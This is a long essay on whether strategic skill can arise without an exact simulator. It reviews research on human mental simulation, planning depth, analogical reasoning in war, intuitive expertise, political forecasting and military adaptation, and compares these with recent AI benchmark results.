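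Newer work supports the idea that the two can be separated. *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* describes an experiment in which Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a model on changing patterns on a grid before it saw any language. Each pattern followed a different random rule, so the model could predict what came next only by working out the rule. Training on about 160 million tokens of these patterns helped the model learn language afterwards more than training on ten times as many tokens of ordinary web text did. The patterns contained no human knowledge. Some of what a learner needs in advance therefore seems to be practice at finding hidden rules, and developers can produce unlimited amounts of that practice with very simple simulators.

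The dispute continues. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, questions whether language models owe their success to computation alone, and quotes Sutton's remark that they are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". According to *Learning from Experience* (2026), Silver has left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, with reported first funding of about $1 billion. Developers already combine the two approaches by pretraining a model on text and then using reinforcement learning on tasks with answers they can check.

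Text has gaps that matter to a strategist. Governments keep their most important deliberations secret for decades, winners write more of the memoirs, and a good negotiator may be unable to explain what she does. But no human general has read more than a tiny part of what is available. A language model can draw on far more campaigns than Napoleon studied, although it has no experience of commanding one.

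### What the hidden training changes

This hidden training is most damaging to versions of the argument that assume intelligence needs little data. Every successful commander relied on an evolved brain, a long childhood and the recorded mistakes of many soldiers who died. Cortés's success is therefore not evidence that a new AI system could out-plan the world by pure reasoning.

Ngo's version holds up much better, because he already counts evolution and childhood as preparation for jobs that nobody can simulate.

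The reply also weakens the sceptics' own case. If evolution, childhood and recorded history count as a training environment, then a noisy environment with no resets, aimed mostly at other things, was enough to produce every human strategist. That makes it hard to argue that strategic skill requires an exact simulator. Sceptics can still say that this training produced only human strategists, and that a machine which learns from the human record may end up no better than the people in it. AlphaProof got past that limit with the help of an exact checker, but no such checker exists for war.

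## How people plan without an exact simulator

A commander who can't rehearse a river crossing can still imagine it. He can picture the enemy's guns on the far bank, see the attempt fail, and choose another place to cross. He can repeat this as often as he likes without losing any lives. This is a lot like having a simulator, so we can reasonably ask whether people ever planned without one.

The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) that the brain carries a "small-scale model" of the outside world and of the person's possible actions. People can try out several actions in the model and prepare for a danger before it arrives, much as engineers work out whether a bridge will stand before they build it. Using an approximate inner model to imagine the results of possible actions is called mental simulation.

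Mental simulation, like the simulator used to train Ataraxos, allows quick trials and easy resets, but it doesn't reliably predict what happens next. When commanders imagine the enemy's reply, they rely on the same beliefs they used to make the plan, so a mistaken belief about the enemy can make both the plan and the imagined reply wrong. Matlin found the same problem in open-ended wargames.

### Repeating what worked or working out what follows

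People don't always simulate before they act. Someone who returns to a restaurant because the last meal was good is making a model-free choice, which repeats what worked before. A model-based choice is based on predicting where each action is likely to lead, as when a driver hears that a bridge is closed and takes another road. A purely model-free driver would keep driving to the bridge until enough wasted trips had weakened the habit.

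The two methods usually lead to the same choice, so they are hard to tell apart. In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) designed a two-step task in which the methods lead to different choices. Seventeen people played about 200 rounds each. In each round, the player first chose between two symbols, here called A and B. A led to a pink screen 70% of the time and to a blue screen 30% of the time, while B did the reverse. The player then chose between two more symbols on that screen, each with its own chance of paying money. These chances drifted slowly, so the players had to keep learning.

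Suppose a player chooses A, lands on the blue screen by the less likely route, and wins. A model-free player chooses A again because A came before a win. A model-based player switches to B because blue now looks better and B usually leads there. If the player thinks the best symbol on blue wins 80% of the time and the best on pink wins 40%, A has a 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 52% chance of leading to a win, and B has a 68% chance.

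The players used both methods. A win made them more likely to repeat their first choice, as expected from habit, but the size of the effect depended on whether they had arrived by the usual route, which matters only to someone with a model of the game. Daw and colleagues fitted a mixture of the two methods to each person's choices and found median weights of 61% for the model-free method and 39% for the model-based one.

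The 39% is not a general measure of how much people plan. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* notes that the original task gave players little incentive to use a model, and that a newer version rewards planning more strongly. People might well plan more in a war, where the stakes are much higher.

Model-free learning is of limited use in strategy because it needs repetition and adapts slowly when the goal changes. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) conjectures that a competent player of the Atari game Frostbite could adopt a new goal, such as finishing with the lowest possible score, with little or no extra practice. A model-free program would have to learn the new task from new rewards, even though the game's rules had not changed.

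### Rough physics

Researchers can most easily measure how good an inner model is when they know the right answer. In *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013) showed 13 people 60 towers, each a random stack of ten blocks, and asked whether each would fall. They compared the answers with those from two versions of a physics program like those in video games. One version had the exact position of every block. The other ran many times with the blocks slightly out of place and small nudges added, to mimic someone who had seen the tower imperfectly and thought there might be a draught.

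People's average judgements had a correlation of 0.92 with the noisy version and 0.64 with the exact one, where 1 would be a perfect match. They were right about 66% of the time. One tower stood, but it was so delicately balanced that nearly every slightly shifted copy of it fell, and people rated it as one of the least stable.

Battaglia and colleagues estimated from the variation in people's answers that each judgement drew on only about three to seven imagined runs. Practice and feedback didn't improve the judgements, so people apparently already had their model of physics before the experiment. The model was also flexible. With the same settings, the noisy program predicted which way people would expect a tower to fall, to within 45 degrees for 89% of the towers.

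Even if people's judgments about physics match those of a noisy simulation, people may not be running one. *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* points out that they might do equally well using general rules about how objects behave, without playing the scene forward in their minds. On either account, people have a rough, reusable model of physics that is good enough for tasks like stacking dishes.

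### Leaving most of the world out

Even a rough copy of a battlefield would be too much to keep in mind. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, argue that people simplify a problem before they solve it. In their account, the value of a simplified picture is how well the resulting plan works, minus the number of things in the picture.

Experiments with mazes tested this. The planner loses one point for each step and one for each obstacle it keeps in mind. If overlooking a wall would add four steps to the route, remembering it is worth losing one point. Remembering a wall in a corner far from any sensible route saves no points, so an efficient planner leaves it out.

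In the first experiment, 161 people each went through 12 mazes with seven obstacles, then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle, and their ratings followed the predictions. In another experiment, some walls were far from the best route but crucial to choosing it, and 78 people had to pick which of two walls had been in the maze they had just finished. They remembered walls better when those walls mattered to the plan. Other people looked at the same patterns without planning, or followed a trail of crumbs along someone else's route. Their results showed that looking and moving could not fully explain the effect.

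It is less clear how people find the right simplification. To make their predictions, Ho and colleagues had a computer plan a route for every possible set of obstacles. Seven obstacles make 128 sets, so this takes far more computation than planning once with all seven. *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (Chen, Cheyette and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more practical method. The planner starts simulating with very little in mind, looks where the imagined path is heading, and adds an object only when it seems relevant to the simulation.

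The walls in these mazes were all visible and never moved, but an enemy will try to attack through whatever the planner has left out. In 1940, French commanders defended the Ardennes forest lightly because they thought a large armoured force could not get through it quickly, and the main German attack came through there.

### How far ahead people look

*Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) tested whether better players plan further ahead, using a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a four-by-nine board and try to get four in a row. The game has about 12 million billion possible positions, which leaves plenty of room for planning. The researchers fitted a computer model to each player's moves. The model scores a position by counting useful patterns, searches further along promising sequences of moves, drops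 poor ones, and sometimes misses a pattern. Its search included many of the squares that players looked at, which suggests that it resembles how people plan.

Thirty people then played computer opponents over five sessions. Their estimated planning depth rose from about five moves to about six, and their Elo rating rose by 90 points, enough to score about 63% against their former selves. Van Opheusden and colleagues estimate that 36 of those points came from deeper planning and 46 from overlooking fewer patterns. The players didn't get better at judging which patterns were valuable. Among 1,000 users of a phone version, who started out worse at judging this, planning depth, pattern detection and judgment of the patterns' value all improved.

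These depths depend on the model, and van Opheusden and colleagues caution that people plan the first few moves concretely and the later ones more loosely. Planning further ahead doesn't guarantee better play. In another experiment, players given 20 seconds per move looked further ahead than those given 5, but they overlooked more patterns and played no better.

People can adjust how far ahead they plan to suit the problem. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, participants solved puzzles that required looking between one and eight steps ahead, and the planning depth that best explained their first attempt matched what the puzzle required.

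A government entering a war is more like someone playing a game for the first time than someone who has practised it a hundred times. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied first-time play in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, using over 1,000 people and 121 board games, almost all new to the players. The games were variations on noughts and crosses, with different boards, opening moves and ways of winning.

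In one experiment, 238 people read a game's rules, looked at an empty board, and estimated how likely each player was to win. Collins and colleagues could explain the answers with a simple model that simulates about six complete games, in which both players look only one move ahead, trying to build their own line and block the other's. The model accounted for 81% of the variation in people's judgements across the games, about as much as the noise in the data allows. A more expert model that searched about five moves ahead accounted for only 65%. In the 78 games where Collins and colleagues could calculate the true odds, people's estimates were reasonable but far from perfect.

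Another 302 people played some of the games once each. The simple model explained their moves better than either the expert model or random play in 37 of 41 games. It did worse on some unusual games, such as those where completing a line loses. These results all come from small games with open information, of a kind most people know from childhood, so nobody knows yet how shallow first-time planning is in a real conflict. Still, forming a sensible opinion from six imagined games is impressive when Ataraxos needed many millions of real ones to become an expert.

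### Working out the rules

The players in those experiments knew the rules, but in many real situations people have to discover them as they go. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, had 300 people play 90 simple video games. People typically became competent within a few minutes, or several hundred actions. On 67 of the games, a leading reinforcement learning program of the time was more than 100 times less efficient than people. In a game called Bait, where the player pushes boxes into holes to reach a key, the median person finished all five levels in fewer than 1,000 steps. The program took 250,000 steps to solve the first two levels and had not solved the rest after a million.

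Tsividis and colleagues then built a program that learned more like people seem to. It wrote its best guess at the rules as a short computer program, made plans to test the guess (for instance, by touching an object it hadn't touched before), and chose its moves by running the guessed rules forward. In effect, it built a rough simulator while playing. On 79 of the 90 games, its efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's. Its designers helped it a lot by giving it a list of the objects on the screen and a language suited to describing such games. Tsividis and colleagues argue that people get comparable help from evolution, childhood and culture.

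Until recently, people were far better at this than language models. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) tested 517 people and five leading models on 43 small grid worlds, and people did better in every one. They also used a larger share of their actions to reset the world, so they seem to make good use of a real simulator when they have one.

Less than a year later, the gap had closed on a similar test. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar games with no instructions or stated goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, reports that the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It described the games as compact logical rules and planned with them. It scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9% when the test software also preserved its reasoning between moves. People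 remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so the second setup seems the fairer comparison. The exact figures need some caution because Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, reports that ARC Prize revised five metrics after the launch.

Making the rough simulator explicit also helps. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), models wrote each game's rules as a program, tested it against everything they had seen so far, and used it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13% to 95% with this method and a second try at the games it did badly on.

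AI systems can therefore now also do well at building a working model from a little experience. But the rules of these games stay the same while the player studies them, and nothing in them is trying to mislead the player.

### Borrowing a model from another case

When people have too little experience of a situation to build a model of it, they often borrow one from a case they know. The psychologists Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak studied this in the early 1980s using a puzzle in which a doctor has to destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour would also kill the healthy tissue they pass through, and weaker rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

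Only about 10% of people found this solution without help. Gick and Holyoak had others first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, but all are mined, and a large force would set off the mines. The general divides his army into small groups and sends them along different roads to arrive together. About 30% of those who had just read the story solved the radiation problem. Once the experimenters hinted that the story might help, the figure rose to about 75%.

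Most people could use the analogy but didn't notice it on their own, even minutes after reading the story. People notice similar subjects more readily than similar structures, and the story was about a fortress while the problem was about a tumour. Ngo's account of human generality depends on people finding the structure that different situations share, but this experiment suggests that they often need someone to point it out.

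Surface similarity can also suggest the wrong case. In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong examined how American leaders reasoned about Vietnam in 1965, when President Lyndon Johnson decided to send large numbers of ground troops. One of two especially important analogies was Munich, where Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia in 1938 and had to fight him a year later anyway. At a meeting that July, Henry Cabot Lodge, who was about to return to Saigon as ambassador, compared American hesitation to the democracies' indolence at Munich.

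The other was Korea, which Khong considers the most influential. In 1950 the communist North had invaded the South, and American troops had saved the South. Vietnam also had a communist North and a non-communist South, so the comparison came easily. Leaders used it to conclude that they faced aggression by one state against another, to judge how much was at stake, and to predict that sending troops would probably work. They also took a warning from it, because China had entered the Korean War when American forces advanced towards its border. Khong argues that this explains why Johnson chose gradual escalation over the much heavier bombing that some of his advisers wanted.

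George Ball, the under secretary of state, had already explained in a 1964 memorandum how the war in Vietnam differed from the Korean War. South Korea had a stable government, while governments in Saigon kept falling. The South Vietnamese were exhausted after almost twenty years of fighting. The Korean War had begun with a massive invasion across a border, whereas North Vietnam was slowly infiltrating a country that already had its own rebellion. Ball thought France's defeat in Vietnam in 1954 was a better guide, but he did not persuade his colleagues. The war killed about 58,000 Americans and far more Vietnamese, and the South fell in 1975.

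Khong's evidence makes it likely that these analogies influenced Johnson's decision and weren't just chosen afterwards to sell it. He argues that officials used them in private as well as in speeches, and that they fit the particular option Johnson chose, which a general wish to look tough would not explain. The evidence can't show what Johnson would have done without the analogies.

A study of a disastrous war also can't show how often analogies mislead. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Robert Kennedy compared a surprise air strike on Cuba to Pearl Harbor, and the comparison helped turn his brother's advisers towards a blockade.

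### What language adds

Language lets people get a model from someone else. The people in Collins's first experiment could judge a game they had never seen played because they had learned the rules from a few sentences. In 2020, Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare found that people made mostly model-based choices in a version of Daw's two-step task when they received a fuller explanation of its structure. A short, accurate explanation can evidently replace a lot of trial and error.

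Language also lets people share a plan for something none of them has done before. A commander can tell one unit to cross at dawn, tell another to wait for its signal, and tell both to use the ford if the bridge is down. Each soldier needs to understand only part of the plan. Chimpanzees hunt together, but as far as anyone knows they can't agree to do something on a later day only if certain conditions hold.

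Putting a model into words also exposes it to criticism, because nobody can correct an assumption that a general keeps to himself. Ball could list what was wrong with the Korean analogy because his colleagues kept stating it. But a short comparison like "another Munich" spreads more easily than a careful correction like Ball's 67-page memorandum.

### Which side rough simulators help

Humans have always had rough simulators, which they build from experience, borrow from other cases or learn from other people. The claim that they succeeded "without simulators" can therefore only mean without exact ones.

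On balance this helps the argument from human success, which assumed no more than that. The experiments also suggest that people manage without an exact simulator by using a rough model, and machines can now build the same kind of model in simple games. Anyone who thinks superhuman strategy needs an exact simulator has to explain why a good approximate one would not be enough.

Sceptics can reply that a rough simulator is only as useful as it is accurate, and question whether an AI system could get an accurate model of a rival government. An AI system can learn a video game's rules within a few hundred actions, but a government may behave one way for years and then differently in a crisis, and it has good reasons to hide its intentions.

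The experiments also offer some support for the weak-strategy reply, since people imagine only a handful of outcomes and often look just a few moves ahead. A machine could imagine millions of outcomes, but that would correct only some of the errors. Suppose each imagined run of a campaign misjudges its length by about ten weeks at random, and a false assumption also makes every run five weeks too short. The average of six runs will typically be wrong by about six and a half weeks, and the average of a million runs will still be wrong by five weeks.

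Johnson's advisers needed a better model of Vietnam, and imagining the Korean War a million times would have done little to help. Long experience improves a model only when events show clearly where it was wrong, which seldom happens in war and politics.

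## When experience produces sound judgement, and why war and politics rarely allow it

In some jobs, events do show people clearly where they went wrong, and with enough practice they learn to judge a situation well at a glance. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, tried to work out which jobs these are. The two psychologists expected to disagree, because Gary Klein had spent much of his career studying experts whose intuitions he admired, while Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his showing how often intuition goes wrong.

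### Fire commanders and clinical psychologists

Klein's best-known subjects were the commanders of firefighting crews. In the 1980s he and two colleagues found that commanders usually considered only one option. The researchers had expected them to compare two, since commanders have no time to consider many. Commanders remembered similar fires and thought of a plan. They imagined carrying it out, changed it if they saw a problem, and turned to another plan only if they couldn't fix the first. More than ten years of practice had taught them to notice signs that a house was about to collapse.

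Some nurses who care for very sick newborns could similarly tell that a baby had a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Interviewers who went through particular cases with them found a range of warning signs, some not yet in the medical literature.

Kahneman's scepticism owed a lot to the psychologist Paul Meehl. In 1954 Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared predictions made by simple statistical formulas with those made by professionals, mostly clinical psychologists, on outcomes such as success at college or violent behaviour. The formulas used only part of the information the professionals had, yet they were more accurate in almost every study. A later review of 136 studies found that formulas did better in 63 and clinicians in 8, with no difference in the rest.

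Kahneman read Meehl's book in 1955, while he was assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt sure that he could tell who would do well, and he still felt sure after results from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no value.

Kahneman and Klein had studied different kinds of work, but they agreed so often that they subtitled their article "A Failure to Disagree". Both accept that skilled intuition is a form of recognition, in which something about a situation reminds the expert of what they learned from earlier ones. Experts can learn this only if their environment is regular enough to offer reliable clues and they have had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Burning buildings usually show some signs before they collapse, and a fire commander soon finds out whether he read them correctly. A psychologist who predicts that a patient will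 become violent has weaker clues and may wait years to find out whether the prediction was right.

An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is sound, because a mistaken intuition feels just like a sound one. It is safer to judge the intuition by how predictable the environment is and what chance the expert has had to learn it.

### Kind and wicked environments

The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls a learning environment "kind" if feedback is plentiful and accurate, and "wicked" if it is missing or misleading. His example of a wicked environment is that of a physician in early twentieth-century New York who was famous for spotting typhoid before the symptoms were obvious. The physician examined patients by feeling their tongues and didn't wash his hands, so he was giving them the disease, and each new case seemed to confirm his diagnosis.

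*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) makes the distinction more exact by comparing the setting in which someone learns with the setting in which they apply what they learned. The environment is kind if the two settings match apart from random error, and wicked if they differ systematically. For example, a manager who hires only people with high test scores never sees how the others would have performed, so she can't learn from experience how good the test is. Hiring more people the same way wouldn't help. A changing environment is also wicked, unless the learner can work out the pattern of change, as people do with the seasons.

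### How much practice a war leader gets

Kahneman and Klein write that in warfare, as in poker, the best moves sometimes lose but reliably improve the odds, so there is something to learn. They are much more pessimistic about long-term political forecasts. They write that the twentieth century would surely have been very different if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, but that nobody can say how.

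If they are right about war, the main obstacle for wartime leaders is a lack of practice. A keen poker player can play thousands of hands in a month, while most heads of government lead their country in one major war or none. Suppose a leader is "90% sure" of victory before each of three wars, but leaders this confident win only 60% of the time. He still has a 22% chance of winning all three and seeing no reason to doubt his judgement. A leader who is right to be 90% sure each time has a 27% chance of losing at least one.

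*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) describes why outside observers also struggle to assess judgement in war and politics. If a general gives himself a 70% chance of winning a battle and then loses, nobody can tell whether he misjudged the odds or was unlucky. Researchers can normally solve this by collecting many such judgements, but important national security events are rare, officials seldom state their odds, and governments keep the most important judgements secret.

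Feedback also comes late and can be misleading at first. Senior officials in the Bush administration assumed that American forces could easily stabilise Iraq after removing Saddam Hussein. Those forces reached the centre of Baghdad in about three weeks, and for a while the invasion looked like a success. Sometimes there is no feedback at all. A government that builds up its army to deter a neighbour, and is then left in peace, can't easily find out whether the neighbour had ever planned to attack. If the build-up frightens the neighbour into arming, the government may even repeat the physician's mistake and take this as proof that the danger was real.

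Bad experiences can also stop people from learning more. In what Hogarth and colleagues call the hot stove effect, someone who gets a bad result avoids that option afterwards and never discovers whether the result was typical. Eighteen American soldiers died in a battle in Somalia in 1993. Although the cases were different, the memory of those deaths was a major reason the United States was very reluctant to intervene the next year in Rwanda, where a genocide killed hundreds of thousands of people.

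Unlike a fire, an enemy can mislead a commander on purpose. Egypt held repeated exercises near the Suez Canal in the years before the 1973 war. Israel went on alert in the spring of 1973, and no attack came. Egypt had therefore supplied much of the experience the Israelis had learned from by October, when Israeli intelligence took another build-up for an exercise and Egypt attacked.

Conditions for learning from experience are better at lower ranks. Klein's account of how fire commanders decide also fits military command. A tank crew can practise a manoeuvre fifty times while an instructor points out mistakes. Kahneman and Klein say that most professionals are skilled at only some parts of their work, and that this often makes them overconfident. An officer could become very good at fighting battles while learning little about when to start a war.

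### Tetlock's experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested whether political experts had learned to predict events despite all this. He asked 284 people, including economists, political scientists, journalists and intelligence analysts, to predict elections, growth, wars and much else. They made about 28,000 predictions in total, according to *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011).

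A typical question had three possible answers. Growth might be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or higher, and the experts rated how likely each was. The average expert did only slightly better than someone who gave all the answers equal odds, and slightly worse than a simple rule that predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models beat everyone. According to a review of *Superforecasting*, Tetlock's later book with Dan Gardner, about 15% of the events that experts gave little or no chance happened anyway, and about 27% of their sure things did not. (The review counts 82,361 predictions, probably because it treats each of the three ratings as one.)

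The experts typically had a doctorate and an average of twelve years' work in their field. Yet *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins's summary of Tetlock's 2005 book, reports that neither more experience nor working on their own subject made their forecasts noticeably better. One would expect this if their careers had given them a lot of knowledge but little useful feedback. Kahneman and Klein go further and say the task itself was impossible. That seems too strong, since the statistical models found regularities that the experts had missed.

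When feedback did come, many experts explained it away by saying that the event they had predicted had nearly happened, or by remembering that they had given the actual outcome better odds than they really had. Tetlock used the odds they had stated beforehand to work out how far each surprise should have changed their minds. The people he called foxes, who drew on many small ideas and distrusted grand theories, made 59% of the change they should have. Hedgehogs, who applied one big idea to everything, made only 19% of it and were also worse forecasters.

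Tetlock's study probably makes experts look worse than they are. The economist Bryan Caplan objected on Econlib (2005) that its questions were badly skewed toward hard ones, and that on easy ones the experts would have done far better than random guessing. Undergraduates at Berkeley did much worse than the experts. Tetlock had also promised the experts anonymity and offered no prize for accuracy, so many may have answered without much thought.

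Even very long forecasts are not always hopeless. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, examined forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists had done better than generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting which borders would change. Tetlock and colleagues warn that the samples were small and the forecasters rushed. The researchers had also deliberately chosen variables that change slowly, to give the forecasters a reasonable chance.

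### Forecasters who reliably did better

In 2011 IARPA, the American intelligence community's research agency, began a forecasting tournament between five university-based teams. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, most questions were about events between a month and a year away, and a reasonable answer was a probability between 10% and 90%. One question was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013.

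IARPA judged the teams by their Brier scores, which measure the squared gap between a forecast and what happened. In the simplest version, someone who gives an event a 75% chance scores (1 − 0.75)² = 0.0625 if it happens and 0.75² = 0.5625 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a confident mistake raises the score a lot.

The winner was the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock led with the psychologist Barbara Mellers. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that the project's best method of combining forecasts was on the right side of 50% on 86.2% of daily forecasts. It beat the plain average of untrained volunteers working alone by 60%. The project assigned volunteers to conditions at random, so it could estimate what helped. Training improved accuracy by about 10%, and so did working in teams or prediction markets. The project trained people to start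 from how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates, and to watch for wishful thinking.

Better ways of combining the forecasts added another 35% over a simple average. One pushes the average away from 50%. Suppose three advisers start with no reason to favour either answer, each finds separate evidence, and each arrives at 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. Multiplying the odds gives 343 to 27, or about 93%. If all three had read the same report, the combined forecast should still be 70%. Tetlock told 80,000 Hours, in *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, that the size of the push should depend on how diverse the forecasters' viewpoints are.

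Each year the project also put its top 2% of forecasters into elite teams and called them superforecasters. They continued to do well, although some experts had predicted that their luck would run out. In the second year, their averaged forecasts easily beat the targets that IARPA had set for the fourth year. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) analysed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people about 199 events, and found that the same people tended to do well throughout the two years. The best forecasters were good at spotting patterns, knew more about politics, changed their forecasts more often, and saw forecasting as a skill that needs practice.

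People can therefore be skilled at forecasting politics, at least up to a year ahead. But the tournament was a kinder environment than most governments have, because every question had a clear answer and every forecaster got a score. It also left out much of what a strategist needs to know. When a president falls from power, for example, nobody can check whether a different policy would have saved him.

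### What two minutes of training did for officials

Volunteers in a tournament may not be much like the people who advise governments. Friedman, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, surveyed 1,894 officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO members and partner countries. They made up nearly all the students on the courses he worked with at four military colleges. They made 63,130 judgements about how likely statements were to be true. One statement was that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

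When the officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true 57% of the time. When they were certain that a statement was true or false, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.280, and 68% of the officials scored worse than the 0.250 they would have got by answering 50% to everything. They had some knowledge, since the statements they rated as more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence roughly cancelled out its effect on their scores. Members of the public who took one of the surveys were about as overconfident.

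The officials also leaned towards believing whatever the question proposed. Friedman asked half of one group to estimate the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half to estimate the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two average answers should add up to 100%, but across 280 such pairs they added up to 110%. An adviser may therefore be too hopeful if asked only whether the enemy will give in, or too alarmed if asked only whether it is about to attack.

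Before the survey, a random group of officials spent about two minutes reading that earlier participants had been overconfident and that nearly all of them would have scored better with less certainty. This group's average score was 0.274, against 0.291 for officials who hadn't read the explanation (lower is better). That is a large gain for two minutes of reading, although the group would still have done better by answering 50% every time. About 91% of the improvement came from being more cautious, and the officials did not become much better at telling true statements from false ones. Each official took only one survey, so nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

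A survey also measures first impressions, which colleagues and superiors may correct before a government acts on them. Friedman cites a study that found Canadian intelligence analysts were underconfident across 1,514 forecasts. But leaders often have to decide quickly, and Friedman also found that the officials were somewhat more overconfident on questions about the future than on questions of fact.

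### What follows for a machine

Machines that learn from how their decisions turn out need feedback just as people do, so this evidence supports the simulator objection. A machine that learned strategy from the results of wars would have the same few wars to learn from as everyone else, with the same late and ambiguous results. Hogarth and colleagues found that people judged probabilities quite accurately after watching a simulated random process play out many times. But someone has to understand a process well enough to simulate it, which is especially difficult for war.

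Even so, human judgement was clearly not at its limit, because forecasters improved through training, teamwork and better arithmetic without needing an exact simulator. This also counts against the version of the weak-strategy reply in which nobody could plan much better than people do now. A government that learns its 90% confidence should be nearer 60% might decide not to start a war, which may be worth more than a clever plan for fighting it.

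A machine can sometimes surpass the people it learns from, too. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinicians who had judged from personality tests whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he built a formula that imitated how that clinician weighed the test results. On new patients, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Unlike a person, a formula doesn't judge the same case differently on different days.

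So a system trained on human strategic judgement could outperform its teachers just by being more consistent. How much better it could be is uncertain, because consistency can't supply knowledge that none of the teachers had. Kahneman and Klein add that such formulas need many similar cases, a measurable result, and fairly stable conditions. Goldberg had 861 patients who had all taken the same test, which is far more similar cases than any general has had in war.

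## How slowly armed forces learn, and at what cost

Armies have often taken years to adopt methods that some of their own officers already knew, and they lost hundreds of thousands of men in the meantime. An army should learn much faster than any of its members. A general may take part in only one or two major wars, but an army can collect what thousands of soldiers have learned and teach it to recruits long after those soldiers retire. A machine that could shorten the delays in adopting better methods might be very valuable, depending on what causes them.

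### Who makes an army change

The political scientist Barry Posen argued in *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984) that armed forces rarely make big changes unless civilians push them. Politicians don't know enough to write new doctrine, which is an armed force's agreed way of fighting. According to Small Wars Journal, Posen thinks they therefore rely on mavericks, officers who already want change. His best-known case is British air defence in the late 1930s, when ministers made the Royal Air Force spend more on fighters, although many of its leaders preferred bombers.

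Stephen Rosen found gaps in Posen's cases and looked for causes inside the armed forces. In *Winning the Next War* (1991), he argued that change comes when respected senior officers support a new way of fighting and create a promotion path for younger officers who practise it. The US Navy made good use of aircraft carriers partly because its pilots could expect to become captains and admirals. This kind of change can take a generation, since the young officers first have to rise through the ranks.

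The historian Williamson Murray (2009) argues in *Military Adaptation in War* that armed forces adapt faster in war if they have honestly tested their ideas against evidence in peacetime. Most instead try to make the war fit their ideas, and change only after heavy losses. Before 1939, the Royal Air Force did little to find out whether its bombers could locate a target at night. In 1941 an official study of photographs found that only about a third of the crews who reported attacking their target had come within five miles of it.

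Murray also describes a conflict between discipline and learning that even a well-run army can't fully escape. Soldiers who obey without question hold together better in battle, but an army learns only if people at the bottom are willing to tell their superiors that they are wrong.

In a 2006 review of this research, Adam Grissom pointed out that scholars knew a lot about changes that began with politicians and senior officers, but far less about those that began with units in the field. Ukraine's use of small drones is a clear recent example of change that began in the field. Greco (2025), in *Tactical Innovation in the Military*, notes that it started with individual units and civilian hobbyists, who bought or built whatever they could, rather than with a decision at headquarters.

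These explanations are easier to combine than the debate over them suggests. A unit at the front may discover a better method, but someone with authority still has to make the rest of the army use it. On the Western Front, getting the rest of the army to use a new method often took longer than discovering it.

### The Western Front, 1914 to 1918

Europe's generals knew in 1914 that modern guns would kill huge numbers of attacking soldiers. According to Murray, they also expected that a long war would ruin their countries, so they thought more about how to make troops endure losses than about how to reduce the losses. France suffered some 300,000 casualties in the first two weeks of fighting. By December both sides were stuck in trenches. Winston Churchill, then navy minister, warned the prime minister that neither side might be able to break through, and predicted that several hundred thousand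 men would be "spent to satisfy the military mind on the point".

One French general, Philippe Pétain, came close to a solution within months. In May 1915 he attacked Vimy Ridge with heavy naval guns, whose crews used aerial photographs and weather data to aim accurately. His infantry advanced as soon as the shelling lifted and took much of the ridge, but then lost it because they had moved beyond the range of their own artillery. Pétain concluded that nobody could break through under the conditions of 1915. He wanted the army to treat the war as a siege and switch to the defensive while it retrained its troops and acquired heavier guns. The high command promoted him but rejected his advice. Its next big offensive, in Champagne, used almost 1.7 million shells and failed. France lost 1.5 million men killed, wounded or missing in 1915.

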